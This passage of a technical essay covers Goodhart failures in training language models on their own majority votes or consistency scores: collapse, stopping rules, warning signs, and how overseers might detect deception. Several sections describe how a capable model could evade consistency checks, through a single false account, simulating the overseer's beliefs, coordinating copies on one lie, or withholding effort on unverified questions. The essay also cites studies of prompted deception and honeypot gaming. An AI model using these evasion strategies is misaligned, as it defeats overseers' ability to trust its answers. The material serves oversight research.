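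The most direct way to choose a stopping point is to measure accuracy on a few labeled questions during training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets, so stopping there preserved almost all of the improvement. All of these sets covered only mathematics, so a developer who cares about several subjects should include labeled questions from each.

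Here is an invented log for a run with 200 labeled questions:

| Step | Training reward | Accuracy on labeled questions | KL from the original model | Questions given the most common final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 30% | 0 | 3% |
| 200 | 0.62 | 44% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.05 | 3% |
| 600 | 0.75 | 49% | 0.07 | 4% |
| 800 | 0.97 | 21% | 0.60 | 70% |

The developer should keep the model from step 400. The one-point drop by step 600 is a difference of two questions and could easily be chance. If 30 questions changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference would be about $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ questions, or 2.7 points. A reasonable rule is to stop once accuracy falls more than 6 points below its best value and return to the best saved version. Because collapse can take only a few dozen steps, the developer should measure and save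 often.

The best of many saved versions probably scored highest partly by luck, as in regressional Goodhart. The 50% is therefore a slightly optimistic estimate, and the developer should measure the final model's accuracy on new labeled questions.

### Making collapse less likely

The penalties that researchers have used to limit drift were too weak. Shafayat and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 in the run where their model ended up answering 1 to everything. The formula for the odds suggests why this didn't help. If the penalty always refers to the original model and the majority answer doesn't change, training stops after the equivalent of one full update. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 would stop at 0.64. To keep it below 0.90, $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.38. Even with $\beta = 0.005$, the odds could grow by a factor of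 $e^{200}$, so the penalty would have no practical effect. This comparison is rough because training programs scale rewards and penalties differently. A penalty strong enough to limit drift would also hold back correct answers.

Keeping the pseudo-labels fixed works better. Shafayat and colleagues stored one set of majority votes from the original model and trained on those. This run was stable and about as accurate as the one with changing labels. With fixed labels, the degenerate solution of answering 1 to everything is rewarded only on questions whose stored label is 1. The model still has to train on fresh answers. In the extreme experiment where test accuracy fell to zero, the labels were fixed too, but the model also kept training on its old answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that stored labels become less useful as the model improves.

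The third option is to train on a small dataset, which suits a developer who mainly wants better answers to a particular set of questions. The 32- and 128-problem runs were safe, and training on the 40 problems of one competition improved accuracy on those problems and on another competition. Training probably stays stable because the model soon agrees with itself on every problem, which leaves nothing to reward, and because the model changes less overall. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

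The limit on training set size depends on the model and the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B didn't collapse in ten passes over 919 AIME problems. It also remained stable for three passes over the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and did about as well as when trained on all of DAPO with true answers. Shafayat and colleagues could pick the easiest third without labels by choosing the problems with the largest majorities. This fits Ding's theory, in which a shared push has less effect on questions the model answers confidently. Choosing problems this way could fail on subjects where the model is confidently mistaken, and Shafayat and colleagues note that longer training might still lead to collapse.

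### Forecasting how long a model will last

A developer can also compare models by deliberately causing them to collapse. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the first step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards from majority voting match the rewards an answer key would give. They use settings that speed up collapse. Seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse, and those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The seven test runs used 1.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, compared with 6.7 billion for full training of all seven models.

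They describe this forecast as needing no labels, but their definition compares the rewards with an answer key. A developer without one would have to use another sign of collapse, such as a reward close to 1. The forecast is also better for choosing a model than for choosing a stopping point, because the order of the models stayed about the same under different settings while the number of steps changed.

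Rahman and colleagues suggest another test, which needs only eight labeled problems. They trained models on the true answers to those problems and recorded when the reward came within 1% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55. The models that reached this point quickly were generally the ones that failed when trained on majority votes or wrong labels. In the Llama models, correct answers in mathematics often came with reasoning that didn't support them, so the researchers think these models were memorizing the answers.

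### Warning signs in the logs

Between measurements on labeled questions, several numbers can warn the developer, though each can also mislead.

| Sign | Evidence | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward suddenly jumps toward 1 | It coincided with the collapse on DAPO | It also approaches 1 in safe runs on very small datasets |
| KL from the original model jumps | It coincided with the same collapse | No single threshold fits every run |
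| Entropy changes sharply | It fell in He and colleagues' runs | It rose in Shafayat and colleagues' collapse, where the text became random and only the final answer was constant |
| Answers get much shorter or repeat themselves | Both happened with confidence rewards | Majority-vote training declined without either |
| Majority answers stop changing | This came before the fall in accuracy | It also happens when the model settles on correct answers |

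Lin and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of questions whose majority answer has changed since the previous step. It gives some advance notice, unlike a jump in reward. They used it to adjust training automatically by reducing the reward on questions with unstable majorities, giving a small reward to strong minority answers, and often skipping questions whose majority answer had become fixed after competing with other answers. Across four sets of problems, average accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 29.2% with this method and 24.1% with ordinary majority-vote training. Qwen3-4B improved less, from 57.6% to 59.7%.

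A developer can also check how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions. This check would have exposed the model that always answered 1, but it would have missed the collapse in Ding's network with the balance reward, because that network's answers remained evenly split between "yes" and "no". Only a comparison with the correct answers could reveal that its accuracy had fallen to chance.

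## Checking whether a capable model passes without giving its best answer

In adversarial Goodhart, the model represents the check, or what the overseer believes, and uses this to choose its answers. It may give a worse answer than one it has available because the worse answer will pass. By contrast, a model that collapses into answering 1 to every question passes the check without needing any information about it.

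Manheim and Garrabrant note that such an agent can do harm through any of the other three mechanisms, for instance by pushing the system into an extreme region, so we can't identify this failure from the scores alone. In this failure, the model's answers would change if it expected a different check, a different overseer or no check, whereas a model with an ordinary misconception would repeat it regardless. A consistency reward can create this behavior, as in the cobra effect, but a model may also acquire it in earlier training.

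### False accounts and obvious answers

The simplest way to be coherent without being correct is to answer everything from one false account, like the model that treated every well as 250 meters deep. An overseer might try to break up such an account by questioning separate copies of the model that can't communicate. If each copy picks one of four plausible false answers at random, two copies match only 25% of the time. But if one of the four is the obvious choice and each copy picks it 80% of the time, they match about 65% of the time. Economists call such a choice a focal point. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but can't confer may both go to its best-known landmark. Copies of a model can coordinate this way more easily than people can, because they share all their parameters and so tend to pick the same answer.

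### Answering as a particular person would

A model can also give the answers a person would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the camera, so the diamond still appears on screen after a thief has taken it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. A second part of the system, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

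Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people understand, and two different kinds of reporter do equally well on those. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Their answers differ only where the video would fool the person, which is where the overseer most needs the truth. If the people labeling the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

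The simulated person's beliefs about any one case may be coherent, so Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing inconsistencies across cases. If tampering occurs in two nearly identical situations but is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions it only in the obvious case looks suspicious.

In their more subtle example, which uses correlations, a harmless-looking action makes tampering likely, and the predictor represents this but people don't know it. After this action, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defense of the diamond 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half of the time. A person would put both at 1% and expect the diamond to look safe only 2% of the time. The human simulator combines the predictor's videos with the person's reasoning. In the half of cases where the diamond looks safe, the person would consider tampering and a successful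 defense equally likely and would almost never believe that both had happened.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both, if the two were independent | Both, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 6% | under 1% |

A developer could use the missing overlap in the second row to identify the simulator and penalize it. But a reporter can represent this check too. It can start from the person's beliefs, search for correlations that would look suspicious, and adjust its answers until those correlations disappear.

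Christiano and colleagues ask whether such a strategy always exists and whether it takes little computation. They suspect that it always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. How much computation it needs is less clear. The reporter has to find out where the person's model of the world goes wrong, and running the full predictor many times to do so would take a lot. But a model only twice as large as the person's might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the person's model, running the intermediate model many times could still take less computation than translating the predictor honestly. They consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some check might yet greatly reduce the computation honesty requires.

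Other proposals try to catch the simulator by checking whether the reporter's machinery also helps predict people in other tasks. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an obfuscated human simulator that would escape this check, because it predicts people well inside the reporter but performs badly on those other tasks. These counterexamples are all worst-case thought experiments. They show that a coherent reporter need not be honest, but they don't estimate how often training produces a human simulator.

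### Is the truth easier to keep consistent?

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might detect lies, on the assumption that consistency is easier for a model that tells the truth. The assumption is plausible, but it rests on several premises:

1. The model already has the correct answers, so giving them costs little extra.
2. It makes up false answers one at a time and has to fit each to the others.
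3. The overseer's questions reach the places where the false answers conflict, and the overseer recognizes the conflict.
4. The model can't predict those questions and prepare for them.

If all four hold, asking more questions makes a lying model much easier to catch. With $n$ linked questions, $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of answers could conflict. If a lying model contradicts itself on each pair independently with probability $e$, it passes with probability $(1-e)^{n(n-1)/2}$.

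| Contradictions per pair | 10 questions | 20 questions | 30 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 64% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 83% | 65% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 98% | 96% |

Doubling the number of questions roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so to keep the same chance of passing, the model must cut its chance of an inconsistency on each pair to about a quarter. The overseer can offset a model's greater skill by asking more questions, but only as many linked questions as the overseer can write and verify.

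Honest models also contradict themselves. Suppose an honest model contradicts itself on 1% of pairs of answers and a lying one on 2%. With ten questions, which give 45 pairs, the honest model fails 36% of the time and the lying one 60%. A failed test therefore multiplies the odds that the model is lying by only about 1.6. The overseer needs to know how often an honest model of similar ability would fail.

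The second premise breaks down when the model answers from a single false account, since no pair of answers then needs separate attention. Let each true answer cost $T$ in computation. Let the false account cost $F$ to set up and $f$ for each answer drawn from it. If $f < T$, the false account is cheaper overall when

$$F + fn < Tn, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n > \frac{F}{T - f}.$$

With $F = 100$, $T = 10$ and $f = 2$, this happens from the 13th question on. Asking more questions then favors the falsehood, because the setup work is spread over more answers. The human simulator is one example, since the work it requires depends on the person's model of the world and not on the far larger predictor. A textbook simplification could be another. But $f$ rises if the questions touch on many facts that the overseer can look up, because the false account has to explain each one.

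Experiments on learning support the distinction between scattered and organized falsehood. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on texts that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the probability of all the incorrect solutions the error generator could produce. A model with no preference would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the correct solution got only 43.5–48.8%, and the shortfall below 50% came from differences in length. Training gave the models no incentive to deceive, so this is evidence only that a systematic falsehood can be as easy to learn as the truth.

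*Rift* (2026) looks inside the model for the extra work that lying may take. In a bluffing game, two small models had to invent a falsehood and make a user believe it. By one measure, their activations used more independent directions when they lied than when they answered truthfully, and more still when the instructions also told them to hide the lie. But those instructions were also longer, and the measure can rise with length alone. Even if lying takes extra work, a more capable model may have enough capacity to do it.

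### What has changed since 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted smooth curves describing how the true quality of answers rises and then falls as optimization continues. They left out adversarial Goodhart because their GPT-3-series models, with at most 6 billion parameters, were too weak for adversarial strategies. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models became capable enough.

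Models can now carry out at least part of such a strategy when told to. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) instructed models to deceive the user and stay consistent across 600 trivia, translation and math questions. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the same model answered correctly without the instruction. They then gave the model an unrelated task, followed by a question that either paraphrased the first one or depended on its answer.

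| Model | Deceptive first answers | Deceptive again on the follow-up | Of those, consistent with the first | First deceptions that survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 91% | 75% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B | 80–99% | 7–8% | 47–59% | 3–5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so one follow-up question would have exposed about 31% of o1's deceptions and at least 95% of the other two models'. GPT-4o's repeated deceptions were also consistent, with up to 88% matching the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or announced that it was deceiving.

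These are the closest available figures to a detection rate, but Vaugrante and colleagues weren't testing a detector and didn't report how often honest answers would fail the same comparison. The models could also reread their first answer in the conversation, which made consistency easier. If each further question independently exposed 31% of o1's remaining deceptions, five questions would expose 85%, but a model that has maintained a deception once is probably more likely to do so again.

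Prompted deception may also differ from genuine deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model in such an experiment may be playing a deceptive character without trying to make anyone believe something false. Censored models partly avoid this problem because their developers trained them to withhold information, so no experimenter has to ask for it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), 37.6% of DeepSeek-R1's chat responses contained lies, compared with 3.9% for the reference model, GPT-4.1 Mini. DeepSeek-R1's figure fell to 5.6% with a different prompting method based on next-token prediction. The model evidently had better answers than it gave in chat, although a trained habit could produce this result even if the model doesn't represent an overseer.

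Models also show signs of recognizing tests. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors across model sizes, cites a March 2026 report of an openly available model that games "alignment honeypots", test situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. A model that can recognize a honeypot might also recognize a consistency check, such as a series of paraphrases or a question followed by its opposite. But the report concerned honeypots, so it doesn't show that the model would behave differently on a consistency check.

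A definition of deception can exclude consistent lies. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) treats strategic inconsistency between linked questions as the mark of deception and classifies steady errors as hallucination. A model that maintained a false account perfectly would therefore be classified as hallucinating.

Detectors that read activations don't need contradictions to identify a lie, but they are less reliable on unfamiliar lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when moved from one type of lie to another, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. It also describes an earlier detector that added the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No", and then read the activations. This detector separated deceptive from control responses almost perfectly, but it may not do so on new kinds of deception.

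There is no direct evidence of the complete failure, in which a model recognizes a consistency check, has the right answer, and gives coherent wrong answers in order to pass. Each of these experiments lacks at least one of those elements. The objection that models are too weak no longer holds in general, but nobody knows how often this failure occurs in practice.

### Cross-examination in debate

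In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be weaker than both. A debater defending a false answer can stay vague until it knows which objection its opponent will raise. Cross-examination makes this harder by letting the opponent question a separate copy of the debater, which doesn't see how the opponent will use its answer.

Suppose a debater claims that a bridge can carry a certain load, but its calculation only works if the steel has one strength in the first step and another in the second. If the opponent asks about the strength in the open debate, the debater can give whichever value suits the current objection. If the opponent instead asks two copies of the debater, each of which sees only one of the steps, they may give different values, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

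This works only if the false account leaves some detail undecided. If the debater has settled on one wrong value for the steel, or one wrong value is the obvious choice, the copies will agree. The opponent also has to find a question that the copies answer differently, and the judge has to see why the contradiction matters.

Experiments on debate in general suggest that the judge's ability matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate on code and logic problems improved on the baselines when the judge was above a certain capability level. It worked, for example, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge. Among the judges that didn't improve, some summarized the critic's reasoning without engaging with it, and others were already as good as the critic. Evidence is still missing on whether cross-examination itself exposes false accounts.

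### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict other people's answers. Economists developed it to reward honest reports when nobody can verify them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several participants answer the same question, and another model, the expert, estimates the probability of participant $t$'s answer twice, once with participant $s$'s answer in view and once without it. Participant $s$ earns

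$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

If seeing $A_s$ raises the expert's probability for $A_t$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69. The method averages these scores over all the other participants and experts.

Unlike a majority vote, this method doesn't require the answers to match. A correct answer to a tricky problem may help the expert guess which mistake the other participants will make, while a mistaken answer is less helpful for guessing the correct one. The method also scores explanations of several hundred words, for which a vote is hard to define.

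The guarantee comes from information theory. If all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, and everyone is honest, a participant's expected score is proportional to the mutual information $I(A_s; A_t)$ between its answer and the others'. Replacing an honest answer by some function $\sigma$ of it can't increase that quantity:

$$I(\sigma(A_s); A_t) \le I(A_s; A_t).$$

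No participant can gain by lying when everyone else is honest, so honesty by everyone is an equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

However, another equilibrium can give the same score. If every participant swaps "yes" and "no" and the expert takes this into account, no information is lost, and the inequality becomes an equality. Contrast-consistent search had the same problem with its mirror-image probe. Under the theorem, models are also rewarded for reporting what they believe, so it does not protect against a misconception they share.

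A second theorem lets the participants and experts have different prior beliefs, provided that all of them are drawn from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability $1-\delta$, if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

$$16K \log(K + N/\delta), \qquad \text{where } K = (I_0 + L_0)/\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that a participant could gain by lying, and $N$ is the number of possible answers. $I_0$ limits how strongly two participants' answers are related, and $L_0$ limits how far prior beliefs differ. With $I_0 = L_0 = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, four possible answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires nearly 1,500 participants and the same number of experts. The main experiments used about four participants and often a single expert, so their results don't follow from this guarantee.

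Those results are still encouraging. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which relied on an expert with only 135 million parameters, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. But the training used a fixed set of answers, so the model had little opportunity to search for weaknesses in the score.

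To test detection, researchers compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the share of questions on which the honest version scored higher ranged from 44% to 81%, where guessing would give 50%. If that share were 80%, 25 independent questions would almost certainly identify a model that deceives on all of them, but they would reveal much less about a model that deceives on one question in a hundred.

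Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues compare a small expert to a juror who can't solve the case without an informant, so misleading testimony harms the juror's predictions more and earns the informant a larger penalty. The method also worked on a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. But the correlation between average score and accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

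The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. The method worked better with a 360-million-parameter expert, although results were mixed when three participants were deceptive. The theorems cover a single participant lying alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Copies of one model could have the same effect as collusion if they settled on the same false answer.

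*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* tries to reduce this dependence by using judges built from different base models. It scores them with another measure of mutual information, again without known answers, and proves that judges score higher when they report truthfully. Different base models can still share errors, as the earlier comparisons between companies showed.

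### What an overseer can do

Unpredictable questions weaken the fourth premise of the cost-of-lying argument. Suppose an overseer can write 1,000 questions linked to a claim, and a false account breaks down on 20 of them. If the overseer asks 100 at random after the model has committed to the claim, there is about an 88% chance that they include at least one of the 20. If the model can predict which 100 will be asked, it can prepare for those and ignore the rest. Random selection doesn't help if the false account holds up on all 1,000 questions.

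The overseer should ask each question in a separate context so that the model can't read its earlier answers and fit new ones to them. Honest answers will also agree less often across separate contexts, so the overseer needs a baseline from a model with no reason to deceive. The overseer can check whether the model is simulating a person by changing what the apparent reader believes or has seen while keeping the facts the same. Factual answers that change with the reader's beliefs are a warning sign, though ordinary sycophancy, which requires no strategy, could also produce them.

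Neither measure can expose a complete false account that all copies share. To detect one, the overseer has to tie answers to facts that will become observable later. For example, the overseer can ask a model that claims a machine part is sound to predict the part's vibration readings for the next month. If the overseer later verifies a random 5% of answers and the model can't tell which, the overseer has a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten false answers and a 92% chance of catching at least one of fifty. If the model can tell which answers nobody will verify, it can confine its false answers to those, and the chance falls to zero.

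An overseer can test for this difference directly. Take 400 questions whose answers the overseer already has but the model is unlikely to have seen. Present a random half as questions whose answers will soon become public, and the other half as questions that nobody will be able to check. Here is an invented result:

| How the questions appear | Consistency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soon to be checked | 96% | 88% |
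| Impossible to check | 95% | 71% |

The consistency scores are almost identical, but accuracy differs by 17 points, with a standard error of about 4. Since the overseer assigned the questions at random, differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap. The model might be making less effort on the second group without trying to mislead anyone, but either way it isn't giving its best answers. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence, because a model that recognized both groups as tests would do equally well on both.

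## Telling the four failures apart and choosing a remedy

When accuracy lags behind consistency, the developer has to find out which failure is responsible before choosing a remedy, because a remedy for one failure can be useless against another. The table gives the usual sign of each failure, an experiment that distinguishes it from the others, a remedy that works, and one that doesn't.

| Failure | Sign in the data | Experiment | Works | Doesn't work |
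| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Accuracy rises with consistency, but by less, and top scorers drop back on a new test | Score the same models on new samples and new questions | More samples and questions | More samples, if the errors are shared |
| Extremal | Accuracy rises with consistency up to a point, then falls | Label answers at several levels of consistency, including the highest | Stopping earlier | A KL penalty too weak to limit drift |
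| Causal | Consistency predicts accuracy across models, but raising it helps no more than a control does | Compare the method with a matched control | Adding information, such as labels or documents | Stopping earlier |
| Adversarial | Accuracy is lower where the model expects no verification | Announce verification for a random half of the questions | Verifying answers the model can't predict | More questions of a kind the model can predict |

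Stopping earlier can't fix a causal failure, such as when a model repeats its saved first answers, because there was never an accuracy gain to preserve.

Falling accuracy is the most informative sign. Gao and colleagues showed that if the goal is normally distributed and the noise is independent of it and either normal or very small, the expected goal always rises with the proxy. In their experiments, the goal eventually fell. They concluded that either the noise was of a different kind or a Goodhart failure other than regressional was involved, and they thought extremal failure was mainly responsible.

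### Separating noise from shared errors

More samples help only with errors that vary from one sample to the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a majority vote accordingly. Take a yes-or-no question that a single sample answers correctly with probability $\rho$. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it's right, and let $V$ be the probability that a vote of $m$ samples misses the more probable answer. The vote is then wrong with probability

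$$B + (1 - 2B)\,V, \qquad \text{where } V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

More samples shrink $V$ quickly and leave $B$ alone. If $B$ is 1, shrinking $V$ makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.6 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. A vote of five samples is right 57% of the time, a vote of 25 is right 64%, and a vote of 101 is right 69%. More samples cannot raise the accuracy above 70%. A developer can estimate $V$ without labels by repeating the vote and counting how often the winner changes, but finding $B$ generally takes outside information.

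During training, more samples can speed up collapse. This happened under majority voting and with three of the four confidence rewards that He and colleagues tried. Self-certainty was the exception, but it didn't improve the model much.

### A worked training log

In this invented example, a developer trains a model on its own majority votes and saves four checkpoints. Agreement at the checkpoints is 55%, 75%, 88% and 97%, and accuracy on 400 labeled questions is 42%, 52%, 54% and 31%.

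| Agreement | Accuracy | Accuracy gained per point of agreement | Compatible with | Next measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% → 75% | 42% → 52% | 0.50 | Regressional or causal failure, or no failure | Accuracy of a control trained without the agreement reward |
| 75% → 88% | 52% → 54% | 0.15 | Regressional or causal failure, or the start of an extremal one | Accuracy of the original model's majority votes |
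| 88% → 97% | 54% → 31% | −2.56 | Extremal, causal or adversarial failure | How often unrelated questions get the same answer |

A ratio of 0.50 isn't a failure in itself, because agreement and accuracy need not rise at the same rate. A control trained on the same questions with shuffled rewards can show whether the ten-point accuracy gain came from agreement. If the control also reaches 52%, the gain didn't come from agreement, and the failure is causal. If the control stays near 42%, the training worked, though a developer who expected 20 points was too optimistic.

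The model answered eight more questions correctly as agreement rose from 75% to 88%. If 64 questions changed between right and wrong, the standard error is also eight questions, so the gain may be due to chance. The original model's majority votes can help explain the slowdown. If they were right on 54% of the questions, the model has probably learned to give in one try the answer it would have reached by voting, and more agreement would add little accuracy. If they were right on 65%, there was still room to improve, and training may be turning correct majorities into wrong ones.

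A straight line through the first three points predicts 58% accuracy at 97% agreement, but actual accuracy is 31%. The developer can first count identical answers, which takes minutes and needs no labels. If most unrelated questions now get the same answer, the model has collapsed. If the answers are still varied, the developer can announce that answers to a random half of the labeled questions will be verified. Higher accuracy on that half would point to an adversarial failure or to withheld effort. If accuracy is the same on both halves, the developer can restart from the 88% model with its votes stored as fixed labels. If that run reaches 97% agreement without losing accuracy, the earlier loss came from the changing labels rather than from high agreement.

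Whatever the explanation, the developer should go back to one of the earlier models. The diagnosis matters for the next run.

Real logs are noisier than this one. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, taking the model's most probable answer each time. The unchanged model appeared to lose nine problems and learn six. Most of these changes came from the server processing many requests together. When the researchers sent requests one at a time, changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 samples removed nearly all of the false changes. A developer should therefore run an untrained copy through the same evaluation to see how large a change has to be before it means anything.

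One run isn't enough either. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers that matched its majority vote, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The two-point gain in the invented log is well within that range.

The accuracy of the votes can mislead too. In one reinforcement learning run on majority votes, the votes on training problems became more accurate (from 77.9% to 85.1%) and more unanimous just as the model was breaking down. On the test problems, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. In other runs, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026, *When Self-Belief Misleads*) saw the accuracy of the votes decline steadily before the model's accuracy dropped sharply. So a developer needs to test the model itself, with the same length limit and question types that users will face.

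### Classifying a model that gives one fixed answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model until it answered 1 to everything. This failure is hard to classify because there is a case for three different labels.

The collapse in accuracy looks like an extremal failure because the same reward on the same questions had first doubled accuracy. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy at moderate levels but not near 100%, which fits Manheim and Garrabrant's change of regime. High agreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model that answers every question correctly is also fully consistent. Training had changed the kind of model that produced the agreement.

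That suggests metric manipulation, a causal failure. A model ordinarily agrees with itself because it has worked out the answer, but a model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself without working on the question. Ding's small network supports this reading because it collapsed only when it had a tendency shared by all questions. In a language model, the shared tendency might be a preference for a certain number or for short answers. The label fits imperfectly because in Manheim and Garrabrant's definition the regulator sets the metric directly, and no developer told the model to answer 1.

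A cobra effect fits better in this respect, since the regulator only offers the incentive and the shortcut comes from elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the usual cobra effect as metric manipulation by an agent, but also describe a version where the agent's selection leads to an extremal failure. A collapse could therefore be a cobra effect and either of the others at once. However, cobra breeders know about the bounty and would stop if it ended, whereas a collapsed model would presumably keep answering 1 after the reward ended, because training has changed its parameters.

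The choice of label matters because each one suggests a different repair:

- If the failure is extremal, the developer should stop earlier and keep a saved model.
- If it's metric manipulation, the developer should change the reward so that a fixed answer no longer earns it.
- If it's a cobra effect by a model with aims of its own, the developer should hide the checks and look for similar behavior on other tasks.

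Shafayat and colleagues got good results with the first two repairs, stopping training near the peak and storing the original votes as fixed labels. Hiding the check would not have helped, because the model could answer 1 without knowing about the check.

"Extremal" is probably the best single label for a run already in progress, because it implies that the developer should stop. The causal description is more useful for designing the next run, as long as the developer doesn't read it too narrowly. Ding's experiment with a reward for balanced answers showed that blocking only the fixed answer isn't enough. The developer has to remove the feedback from the model's changing votes to its own labels, because the fixed answer of 1 is only one result of that feedback.

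### Objections to the taxonomy

If one well-documented collapse fits three descriptions, the taxonomy may be flawed. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises several objections to it.

One argument is that regressional Goodhart isn't really Goodhart's law, because the measure doesn't get worse. If seven-footers are better at basketball on average than shorter players, height is still as good a guide at seven feet as it was before. Height was always an imperfect measure, so choosing by it won't find the best player. The post would reserve the name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error.

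This objection is fair as a point about terminology, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. But the unavoidable error is easy to underestimate. The correlation between score and goal weakens among the top candidates, as the post concedes, so a developer who expects a 10-point lead in consistency to bring 10 points of accuracy will be disappointed even if nothing else goes wrong. Dropping the category would leave this disappointment, probably the most common one, without a name.

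The post also argues that the adversarial category is too broad. It proposes separating rewards whose best solution is the wrong behavior from rewards that only push in the wrong direction on the way to the best solution, and it raises the question of whether falsified reports need their own category. Manheim replied in the comments that he and Garrabrant had said this category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He has since written about failures involving several agents, and argues that each is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

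The objection partly applies to consistency scores. A model that answers from one false account, a model that simulates its reader, and a group of copies that settle on the same lie are all adversarial cases, but exposing them takes different tests. So a developer who classifies a failure as adversarial still has to work out how the model gets past the check.

A model's intent can affect which remedy works. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the research on reward hacking as showing that the gap between proxy and goal grows with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. That may be right about where the gap comes from, but if a developer adds a check, a model that represents the checks may adapt its answers to the new one, while a model with an ordinary misconception won't.

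Another complaint is that three of the categories are defined in terms of statistics or causes and one in terms of agents, which makes it hard to prove that they cover every case or exclude each other. They do overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant accept, and the post's author has come to accept this as probably the best anyone can do. Because of the overlap, the taxonomy can't be used to count failures of each kind, but a developer can still check for each of the four.

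Gao and colleagues regard causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional kind and expected the two to look alike in their experiments. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A learned reward may then favor length, and optimizing it produces longer answers that aren't better. Quality then rises more slowly than the reward, just as it would if the reward were noisy, so a graph of quality against reward looks the same in both cases.

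Regressional and causal failures need different remedies. If the problem is noise in the human ratings, collecting ten ratings per answer instead of one will help. If the problem is length, the extra ratings will give a more precise estimate of how much better long answers are on average, but the reward will still favor length. Telling the cases apart requires lengthening answers without adding information and checking whether quality improves. The equivalent test for consistency scores is to make answers agree without adding information and compare their accuracy with a control.

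Gao and colleagues' own formulas also suggest that different failures need different remedies. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the true quality of answers with

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

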